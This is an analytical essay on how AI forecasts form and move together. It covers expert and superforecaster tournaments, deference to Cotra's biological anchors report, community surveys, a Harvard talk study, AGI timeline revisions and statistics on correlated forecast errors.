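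Both groups underestimated AI progress. Three of the questions were about scores on standard AI tests, and a fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
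| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Two rival groups can agree on a forecast and both be wrong, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Averaging their forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose that everyone's forecast is ten points too low, and that each person also makes an individual error of about twenty points, as likely to be high as low. Averaging a hundred such forecasts reduces the individual error to about two points but leaves the shared error at ten. The institute found that using the median forecast instead of individual ones improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, so individual errors did cancel, but the median could not remove the error that everyone made about AI.

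Correlated errors are one of the warning signs of copying described earlier, but they don't prove it here. The participants were all looking at the same published record of AI progress up to mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, and may have been misled by it independently. They also spent weeks in mixed teams, where they could have influenced one another. Their solo forecasts from the first stage could help tell these explanations apart, since the tournament's discussions can't have caused an error that was there before they began. The institute has since planned a panel, LEAP, that surveys the same experts repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when each person's forecast changes.

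The experts were less wrong about AI than the superforecasters, but there are reasons to be cautious about trusting them more on AI risk because of it. Test scores in mathematics, general knowledge and reading all rose because the same kind of model improved, so the four questions provide less evidence than four independent ones would. The experts also overestimated progress in climate technology by more than the superforecasters did. Their median forecast for direct air capture of carbon dioxide in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, against 0.32 million from superforecasters and an actual figure of 0.01 million. The experts may have expected every kind of technology to advance quickly and happened to be right about AI. Across the whole tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between a person's short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risk.

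Superforecasters who underestimated the speed of AI progress have some reason to reconsider the danger. During the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 rose more than fourfold, to above 1.5%, when they assumed that AGI or a comparably transformative AI would arrive by 2070. That would be a large update for them, but they would still be far below the concerned group of 2023.

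### Why argument did not close the gap

If people simply drifted toward the opinions around them, mixed teams and months of contact should have brought the groups' forecasts together. The forecasts did not converge, which counts against simple herding between the groups. This is little evidence about herding within each group, because participants arrived with views they had formed elsewhere, and neither study measured what they would have thought without the people they usually talk to.

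Under certain assumptions, perfectly rational people would have ended up agreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two people reason by Bayes' rule from the same starting probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be identical. Participants in both studies saw many of each other's estimates. The assumption most likely to fail is that they started from the same probabilities, which critics of the theorem's practical relevance have long doubted. Seeing the world as one that changes slowly, rather than one in which smarter species displace others, is a difference in starting points.

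Karger and colleagues prefer another explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't live to see their forecasts proved wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near one, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The overestimate does suggest that these people misjudged opinion outside their own circle. The difference between their near and distant forecasts is weaker evidence, because anyone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it surpasses people will make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and frightening ones for later, whether or not they read selectively. Selective reading could equally explain why the superforecasters did not change their minds.

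People also easily overestimate how often argument changes minds in any field. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said the matter was complicated. If people rarely abandon a theory after running a joint experiment on it, there is little reason to expect them to change their minds about an event that may be decades away.

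The way participants were selected made them even less likely to change their minds. The skeptics of 2023 had already taken part in a 2022 tournament full of arguments about AI, and the researchers chose them because their forecasts there had been below 1%, which excluded anyone those arguments had won over. The concerned participants came largely through Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement, a community that tries to do good by careful reasoning and has worried about AI for years. They had probably read many of the same essays, and some may have known one another, so their 11 forecasts contain less information than 11 independent ones would. Nor do those forecasts show what AI researchers in general believe. The nine superforecasters also shared a culture, in which people value historical frequencies and distrust dramatic stories. With so few people on each side, one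 or two different recruits could have changed the medians, and most of the rankings of cruxes are too uncertain to rely on.

Forecasting skill alone does not seem to explain the divide. Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records and ties to effective altruism, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The superforecasters' 0.38% was for extinction, and a takeover need not kill everyone, but this difference in definition can hardly explain the whole gap. Either a forecaster's community affects their estimate, or forecasters choose communities that already share their outlook.

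The two groups differed most clearly over long theoretical arguments. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 alignment would have a solution on paper, accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic would not change theirs. Skeptics wanted demonstrations. One concerned participant, asked to summarize the skeptics' case, wrote that arguments with many steps, no direct evidence and vague terms such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

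Readers of the institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether this amounts to a real difference in temperament. One pointed out that nobody has ever built AGI and that no technology has ever killed everyone. Skeptics can simply cite that record, while concerned people need a long argument for why the future will be different. On this view, the concerned participants rely on theory because their position requires it, and they might use base rates as readily as anyone on other subjects.

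Another reader accepted this but replied that it doesn't justify the conclusion. The reader argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for their length, and that one that fails to persuade people selected for good judgment is probably wrong too. The reader added that the two sides have unequal stakes. If AI safety researchers are right, they are some of the most important people in history, while superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

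The reply is fair, and the tournament's results partly support it, since simple trend lines did at least as well as individual experts and superforecasters across the 38 questions. The results support it least on AI, the topic most relevant here, where people who habitually expected modest change gave, on average, less than a 10% chance to what happened within three years. Superforecasters also have something at stake, because their reputation rests on not being taken in by dramatic predictions.

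Personality may explain some of the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that the skeptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and early reviewers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to new experience. If such traits affect both which arguments people find convincing and whose company they enjoy, they would help explain who joins each community. Researchers could check this by giving both groups long theoretical arguments on subjects unrelated to AI and seeing whether the concerned participants still found them more persuasive than the skeptics did.

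## Whom the AI safety community relies on, and what its members think the others believe

In October 2022 Sam Clarke directly asked members of the AI safety community how far they relied on their own circle, a question the Forecasting Research Institute's studies had left open. Clarke had noticed that people often stated their AI timelines but seldom explained where they came from. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's forecasts as independent impressions, when everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten people.

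### Whom people said they followed

Ninety-one users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered Clarke's survey. Each ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most on timelines. They could name themselves, meaning they relied on their independent impression.

The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Each was given at least twice as often as any other answer. Next came Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky, Daniel Kokotajlo (a forecaster known for expecting AGI soon), and Eliezer Yudkowsky (a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, who thinks AI will very probably kill everyone). Each of these four was named roughly twice as often as anyone further down. Weighting first choices more heavily than third choices changed the order a little but left the same names on top.

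Clarke and a co-author then grouped the named sources whose views seemed to depend on similar assumptions. They put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's "biological anchors" report in one cluster, MIRI and Yudkowsky in another, and Kokotajlo alone in a third. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano had therefore consulted something closer to one opinion than three.

The respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent the forums' users, let alone the safety community. They also judged for themselves how much reading it takes to have an independent view rather than defer to others. One respondent later admitted being too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from picking up the beliefs of a group of people they spent time with.

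A commenter on Clarke's post thought people often mistake deference for being persuaded. Someone who hears technical reasons why "AI is N years away" may believe they are responding to those reasons when they are trusting the speaker, who also chose which reasons to mention. Clarke replied to a similar point that adopting an argument because it is convincing does not count as deference. That is right as a definition, but few people can tell whether they were convinced by an argument or deferred to the person making it.

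The survey provides direct evidence of deference, which is hard to get any other way, but it doesn't measure how far deference moved anyone's forecast. It is also four years old, and the list of names would probably be different today.

### One report behind many forecasts

Cotra's draft report of more than 200 pages came out in September 2020. It estimated when companies would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

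The method has three steps. The first is to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Cotra used six biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest, based on the computation in one human lifetime, was about 10^28 arithmetic operations, and the highest, based on the computation in all animal brains over the course of evolution, was about 10^41. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of the time, had taken about 10^23. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of the probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

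The second step is to estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount needed, and the third is to estimate how quickly cheaper chips and bigger budgets will increase the amount a company can afford. Transformative AI becomes affordable when the two amounts meet. Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, and she gave about a 15% chance by 2036.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander credits Cotra with correctly expecting that AI would improve mainly through more computation. He blames the forecast's late date mostly on Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%.

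Cotra had warned readers about this number, writing "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends". Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who had compared six image-recognition systems built between 2012 and 2019. They found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra suspected that progress toward transformative AI would be slower than on such a narrow task, and assumed a halving time between two and three and a half years. Even without that adjustment, her estimate of progress would have been far too low. Researchers later learned that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where most of the improvements have already been found.

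Alexander reports that Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. In a simplified calculation, if developers need a trillion times more effective computation, the number of years needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. That gives about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second.

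| Assumption | Yearly growth | Years to grow a trillionfold |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's figures | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
| Cotra's figures, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithmic progress removes more than eight of the ten excess years. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, and the median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

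*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes Alexander's diagnosis, arguing that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Other critics point out that nobody has yet refuted the original forecast. Its standard, an economy growing at 20% a year, is extreme, and AI could surpass people at most work some years before the economy grows that fast.

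Cotra's own forecast has changed a lot. In 2022 she put the median at 2040 and the chance by 2036 at 35%. She wrote early in 2026, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, that forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative. Kokotajlo has also shortened his timelines this year, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

### How many opinions the report was worth

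Many people who had never read Cotra's report still relied on it. Christiano had helped her with it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Karnofsky explained it to lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, part of the essay series that the Forecasting Research Institute later gave its skeptics to read. A forum user who deferred to Cotra and checked the date against Karnofsky was relying both times on the same assumption about algorithms, which was based largely on measurements of six image-recognition systems.

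Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best work on timelines and said that all discussion should begin there. But he went through the spreadsheet, changed the inputs he disagreed with, and got a median of around 2030. People who share a model can therefore still disagree, and their forecasts add information if they choose the inputs themselves instead of copying Cotra's date.

People who used the report's date were all wrong about algorithms in the same direction, which partly meets the test of correlated errors. This does not show that deference caused the error, because Cotra knew of only one other paper that had tried to measure algorithmic progress systematically, and people working separately in 2020 would probably have found the same evidence and made a similar mistake. Forecasters who were not following Cotra did worse on at least one related question, the cost of training runs. Superforecasters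 asked in 2022 expected the largest run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025, according to a participant in a later dispute, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025).

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested instead that social pressure had largely fixed Cotra's answer in advance. If she had used the right figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter meant ordinary motivated reasoning, not deceit, and noted that Cotra's later revisions moved in the same direction as opinion around her. Alexander replied that she had little room to adjust the result, because there was hardly any other research on algorithmic progress and her other inputs were roughly right. The commenter answered that she did have room, because her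 2022 revision had shortened the timeline through about five changes, none of them a simple increase in algorithmic progress.

Cotra's account of her 2022 revision offers some support to both of them. She wrote that most of her social circle believed in short timelines, and that for two years she had constantly heard that her forecast was too long and almost never that it was too short, although most economists and AI researchers would have said the opposite. She also thought that a wish to look consistent might be holding her back from shortening it. Her account doesn't establish what led her to revise the forecast.

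The 2025 dispute began when Yudkowsky claimed that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held badly reasoned timelines, promoted them in public and based funding decisions on them. People who had worked there or nearby disagreed. One said that many staff members had expected AI sooner than the report's forecast, and that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work that assumed shorter timelines or higher risk. Another recalled a 2018 talk in which two people close to the foundation took short timelines seriously but asked the audience to keep this private, because they feared that others would hear only that AI was important and rush to build it.

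If these recollections are accurate, private and public views differed mainly for strategic reasons rather than from a desire to fit in. Outsiders who deferred to the published date would have been relying on an estimate that some insiders did not hold.

### For and against deferring

Deference saves a lot of work. Cotra spent about fourteen months on the bulk of the report. If each of Clarke's 91 respondents had done the same, they would have needed more than a century between them, and most would have produced something worse. A person with only an evening to spare will usually get closer to the truth by finding someone careful and adopting their estimate, as most people do with medical advice.

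Deference can also moderate extreme views. Luke Muehlhauser, who has long worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that since 2010 his own reading of the arguments had been that if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. His all-things-considered view, in which he partly defers to others who have thought about the subject, is more agnostic.

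The case against deference concerns what happens when many people defer at once. Clarke listed three dangers. People can become overconfident from hearing the same few views repeated. Those who talk to one another most can come to agree without good reason. And people who never discuss how they defer may not find out that they are doing it badly, for example by following whoever is most prominent.

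*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) gives an example of the last danger. Earlier that year Yudkowsky had published "Death with Dignity", a post expressing near-certainty that humanity would soon die. The essay argues that the post contained few substantial arguments and would have had much less impact under another name, so its influence must have come largely from Yudkowsky's standing. That is plausible, but readers can pay attention to a post without agreeing with it, and a well-known researcher giving up hope is news even to those who don't share the despair.

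People can also be too quick to reject outsiders. Another commenter on Clarke's post described "anti-deference", in which members of the safety community dismiss a critic such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods will lead to AGI. In this account, they may even become more convinced that AGI is near because Marcus denies it. They are still judging a claim by who makes it. Skeptics and accelerationists can make the same mistake with Yudkowsky's warnings.

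An anecdote from the same discussion supports both sides. In 2018 one forum user heard more than a dozen people say that AI was about to pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. Those people had heard it from other smart people, and the claim traced back to Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind. But Hassabis was right, and AI passed the threshold about a year later.

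The people who deferred to Hassabis benefited from doing so, but their deference misled anyone who counted them as a dozen independent sources. They could have prevented this by saying whose forecast they were repeating. Much of the case against deference is a case against hiding it, which is why Clarke and others advise people to report their independent impressions separately. But disclosing deference doesn't solve the whole problem, because it can't produce a second report as thorough as Cotra's. Someone still has to do that work, even though deferring would be easier and would probably give them equally accurate beliefs.

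### What people think their colleagues believe

People who defer to "the community" also need to know what it believes. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Participants said how much they agreed with various statements, then predicted how much their own community would agree. A gap between a community's actual and predicted agreement is a sign of pluralistic ignorance.

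Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, reported that most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but thought that the community in general did. The researchers also predicted that their colleagues would see alignment work and work on making AI more capable as incompatible, but most disagreed that they were. They were also more hopeful than their colleagues thought about making significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives.

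The same people predicted very accurately which lines of alignment research their colleagues found promising. They probably discuss these choices at work every week, but they learn about timelines partly from well-known forecasts and online arguments, where people who expect AGI soon have more reason to speak up.

The effective altruists made larger errors. The table gives their views on "longtermist" causes, which aim to protect the distant future, often by preventing human extinction.

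| Statement | Actual view | Predicted view |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk and other existential risks are promising causes (average on a five-point scale) | 3.84 | 4.43 |
| Longtermist causes should be effective altruism's main focus (share agreeing) | about 25% | over 40% |
| The movement's shift toward longtermist causes was good (share agreeing) | 25–30% | over 40% |

Berg and his co-authors noticed that the movement's funding matched respondents' predictions of their peers' views better than it matched their peers' actual views. Respondents may have based their predictions on where Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, sent its money.

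A researcher from Rethink Priorities, which runs much larger surveys of effective altruists, doubted that the gap was real. In those surveys, AI risk came close to global poverty as a priority and well ahead of animal welfare, whereas AE Studio's respondents had put both ahead of AI. The most committed members favored work on AI most strongly, as did the more than 500 respondents who worked at effective altruist organizations.

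Berg and his co-authors replied that they had deliberately sampled people who spent over five hours a week on a particular cause. They had also asked how promising each cause was rather than how much money it should get, so respondents could rate every cause highly without choosing between them. The critic accepted that the questions differed but pointed out that the larger surveys also included many highly active people, who still put AI first.

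The critic's objection is more damaging than either side said. Participants predicted the views of the whole community, but AE Studio compared those predictions with the views of 250 volunteers. Berg and his co-authors acknowledged that the predictions resembled the results of an earlier Rethink Priorities survey. If the larger surveys are right, effective altruists understood their community fairly well, and much of their apparent ignorance came from an unusual sample.

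The alignment survey has a similar weakness. AE Studio gave $40 to a charity for each eligible respondent, and 37 of the 93 donations went to AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money. One respondent admitted taking part mainly for that reason and doubted that "alignment researcher" was the right description. About 75% of respondents who had never published a paper supported pausing or greatly slowing AI development, compared with about 55% of those who had. However, about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, and 18% said they helped lead an alignment organization. The accurate predictions about research priorities also suggest that the sample was not very unrepresentative. I am therefore cautious about the effective altruists' results and somewhat more confident that the alignment researchers misjudged timelines.

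*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) covers 59 attendees of an invitation-only summit on existential risk. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 was 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Only 22% thought AGI had at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030.

The leaders agreed most strongly that the community should do more about people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Of the 59, 43 wanted more resources for this. One critic objected that the organizers had invited people who already shared much of their outlook, recommended memos by prominent members that stressed this danger, polled the attendees, and then presented the result as what leaders think. The critic estimated that the invited circle represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.

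An organizer accepted that the guests leaned toward one outlook but thought the memos had little effect. Attendees' votes soon decided which memos appeared most prominently, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading them, though the organizer didn't have the full data to confirm this. Comparing early answers with late ones would help show whether the memos had an effect, since they can't have influenced anyone who hadn't yet seen them.

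### Before and after a talk at Harvard

A study from March 2026 recorded people's views just before and after they heard the case for AI risk. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

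Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, matched anonymous answers given before and after the event by 89 of about 180 attendees. They asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates and six lowered them.

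| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The four groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers finished higher than those who already knew the subject well. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have better appreciated the counterarguments. But the drop among experts came from only two people, so it could easily be chance. The other eight did not change their estimates, as one would expect of people who had already heard the arguments.

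The study comes closer than the other evidence here to separating common evidence from copying, because it records when people's views changed and what they had just heard. But it has no control group of people who answered the questions twice without attending, or after hearing a skeptic instead, so repeated questioning or a wish to please the speaker may account for some of the rise. The study also cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of trust in him. The speaker and the moderator ran the study themselves, and people rated their earlier familiarity only after the event, when the talk could already have changed their sense of how much they had known.

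Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were given the same statement in 2024. The attendees were already interested enough to spend an evening on the subject, so the results may be a reasonable guide to how people join the safety community but a poor one to how the public would react.

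Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose even among people whose estimates stayed the same. It rose most, by 0.80 points, among people who had known only a little about the subject. Some of this increase may be reasonable, because a person who has heard an argument and some objections to it knows more than before. But the newcomers had heard one advocate for about an hour, and those whose estimates changed a lot had reason to wonder whether an hour with a capable skeptic would change them back.

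## AGI forecasts that moved together between 2023 and 2026

People who publish dates for the arrival of AGI revise them often, and since 2023 many have revised them in the same direction at about the same time. In April 2026 one forecaster charted the published dates of well-known people who had given at least two. During 2023 and 2024 most of these people moved their dates earlier, with a few exceptions such as the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. In 2025 the trend reversed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, and the combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, also moved later. Only the writer Benjamin Todd moved his date earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone included who changed their date moved it earlier, as did the forecaster who made the chart.

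Either copying or common evidence could produce a chart like this.

The chart has weaknesses that its maker admitted. The forecasts used different definitions of AGI. The maker looked for forecasts of something close to AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, and accepted both a "superhuman coder" and AI able to do 99% of remote work, which could arrive years apart. Some people changed their own definition between forecasts, which may explain part of the apparent change in their timelines. The maker also guessed many of the uncertainty ranges and rounded the forecasts to four points in time: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. The rounding hides who moved first within each period, the most important information for working out who followed whom.

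The chart also has a selection bias. Someone who thinks AGI is fifty years away has little reason to publish a new date every few months, so the chart mostly shows people who think it could come soon, many of whom know one another. But it has one advantage over an average, which is that it follows individuals. An average can move without anyone changing their mind if different people start answering.

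The Metaculus forecast has that defect, but it covers a longer period. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, its estimate fell from about 50 years away in 2020 to about five years away in 2024. The date then moved back by two years, and in February 2026 the site's users gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition of AGI requires some skill in robotics but not the ability to carry out long projects, so AI could become able to do most office work either before or after it meets the definition.

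### The authors of "AI 2027"

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, described month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and build superhuman AI by the end of 2027. The authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later because they put most of the probability on the years after it. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 to be the predicted date. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing.

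This confusion made later revisions look larger than they were. After the group published new forecasts around the end of 2025, some news articles discussed how far its timelines had moved. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) aims to correct the misunderstandings and shows a more gradual change. Readers had also mixed up the group members' separate forecasts, and the group's website now shows Kokotajlo's by default.

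*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. The scenario had placed the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

In April 2026 the group revised its forecasts for the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By November the whole team expected AI to reach a more demanding milestone in 2027, the ability to replace a company's human researchers.

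Most of the reasons the AI Futures Project gave in April were about public evidence. They relied heavily on METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on software tasks, then finds the length of task that an AI completes 50% or 80% of the time. The forecasters had thought this length was doubling every 5.5 months. Based on METR's improved measurements and results from newer systems, Kokotajlo shortened the figure to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

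The last reason was social. Some researchers at AI companies, whom the group respected, kept saying in public and in private that automated research was coming even sooner than the group thought. The group gave this a little weight, and noted that many other researchers expected a longer wait. It argued that if nobody inside the companies thought automated coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people there do think so must be some evidence for it.

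That is deference, openly declared and explained. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model and read the same data, but in April their medians were still two years apart, which suggests that deference inside the group has limits.

### A panel that answered the same question twice

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys do not depend on people choosing to announce a change of mind. The institute has revised its account of one early question after readers found a flaw in the framing. The panel first answered a question about AI's impact in the summer of 2025, and answered it again between April 20 and May 11, 2026.

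The question used the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade (e.g. credit cards), level 8 is one of the century (e.g. electricity), level 9 is one of the millennium (e.g. agriculture), and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panelists gave a probability for each level that AI might reach by 2040, and the institute used these probabilities to calculate each person's expected level.

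The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the two sets of answers. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose by only 0.07. Of the experts and superforecasters, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer, 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

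About 40 panelists made a large move up and about 29 made a large move down. If those 69 had each chosen a direction by coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur more than one time in five. Strong herding toward a more dramatic view of AI would have produced a more lopsided split, so this result is evidence against it.

It doesn't rule out every kind of herding. People who copy a group's average move toward it from both above and below, and the gap between the average expert and the average superforecaster did shrink from 0.36 to 0.17. Checking for this would require comparing each person's move with their starting position and allowing for careless answers. Someone who hurriedly picked an extreme answer in 2025 would probably pick a milder one the second time without having changed their mind or looked at anyone else's answer.

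The one-point threshold is also wide, since credit cards and electricity are only one point apart on the scale. Nearly everyone in the 74% could have shifted upward together by a fifth of a point.

The panel contradicts the hand-drawn chart less than it first seems to, because panelists were asked how large AI's impact would be by 2040, while the chart recorded dates for AGI. Forecasts also turned from later to sooner during the nine months between the two surveys, so two opposite shifts could have partly cancelled out. Still, the comparison suggests that the unanimity of early 2026 comes partly from looking only at people who announced a revision.

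Forecasters remain very far apart, even though their forecasts moved together. In the spring survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects the panel to agree in 2050, and the median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

### Why a good forecaster's next move is hard to predict

A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not know which way their next revision will go on average. If they did, they should make the revision now. In symbols, if p is today's probability and p′ is next year's, then

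expected value of p′, given what the forecaster knows today = p.

Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2030, and is 70% confident that the coming year's news will raise this to 40%. For the numbers to be consistent, the other possibility must pull the estimate down far enough to balance:

0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × x = 30%, so x ≈ 6.7%.

A forecaster who cannot imagine any news that would lower their estimate to 6.7% should already be above 30%. A long series of moves in one direction therefore suggests that a forecaster is updating too slowly or following others who moved earlier.

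The test applies to one person's successive revisions. If twenty people all move their forecasts to earlier dates in the same quarter, that doesn't show that any of them failed it, because the same surprise may have reached them all. A person can also make several small revisions in the same direction without error if each time there was a small chance of a large revision in the other direction.

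Changes in forecast dates are harder to interpret than changes in probabilities. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any given year, their median is always about six and a half years away, so each year without AGI pushes the date back by a year. This drift is predictable and rational, and it alone may explain some of the lengthening in 2025, although forecasters who think the yearly chance is rising should drift by less than a year per year. Moves toward an earlier date are more informative because they go against the drift.

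The swings between 2023 and 2026 seem to mostly pass this test. The direction changed twice, so assuming that the last trend would continue would have been wrong both times. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward in April, slightly more in August and much more in November, but if each direction were equally likely, three moves the same way would happen one time in four. The fall on Metaculus from 50 years to five is more likely to reflect slow updating, although the site's users changed over that period and may have been surprised more than once.

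The person who made the chart reasoned that forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their own revisions, and so treated other people's past revisions as a reason to revise further right away. This may be a sensible correction for updating too slowly. But if many forecasters do it, each revision becomes a reason for the next, and a swing can continue without further news.

### How many forecasters a crowd is worth

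The second tool measures how much a consensus is worth, whatever produced it. Suppose that n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. An r of zero means that one person's error gives no clue to another's, and an r of one means that everyone makes the same error. If a single forecaster's error has variance v, the average of all n has variance

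v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m fully independent forecasters has variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters are worth | 100 are worth | 1,000 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
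| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

As a crowd of forecasters grows, the number of independent opinions it is equivalent to approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, going from ten forecasters to a thousand adds the equivalent of less than one independent opinion. Adding a few people whose errors are unrelated to everyone else's would help far more.

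A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. In the earlier example, a shared error of ten points and individual errors of about twenty give a correlation of 10² / (10² + 20²), or 0.2, which makes a hundred forecasters equivalent to 4.8 independent ones. Nobody knows the true correlation for AGI dates, because estimating it takes many questions with known answers.

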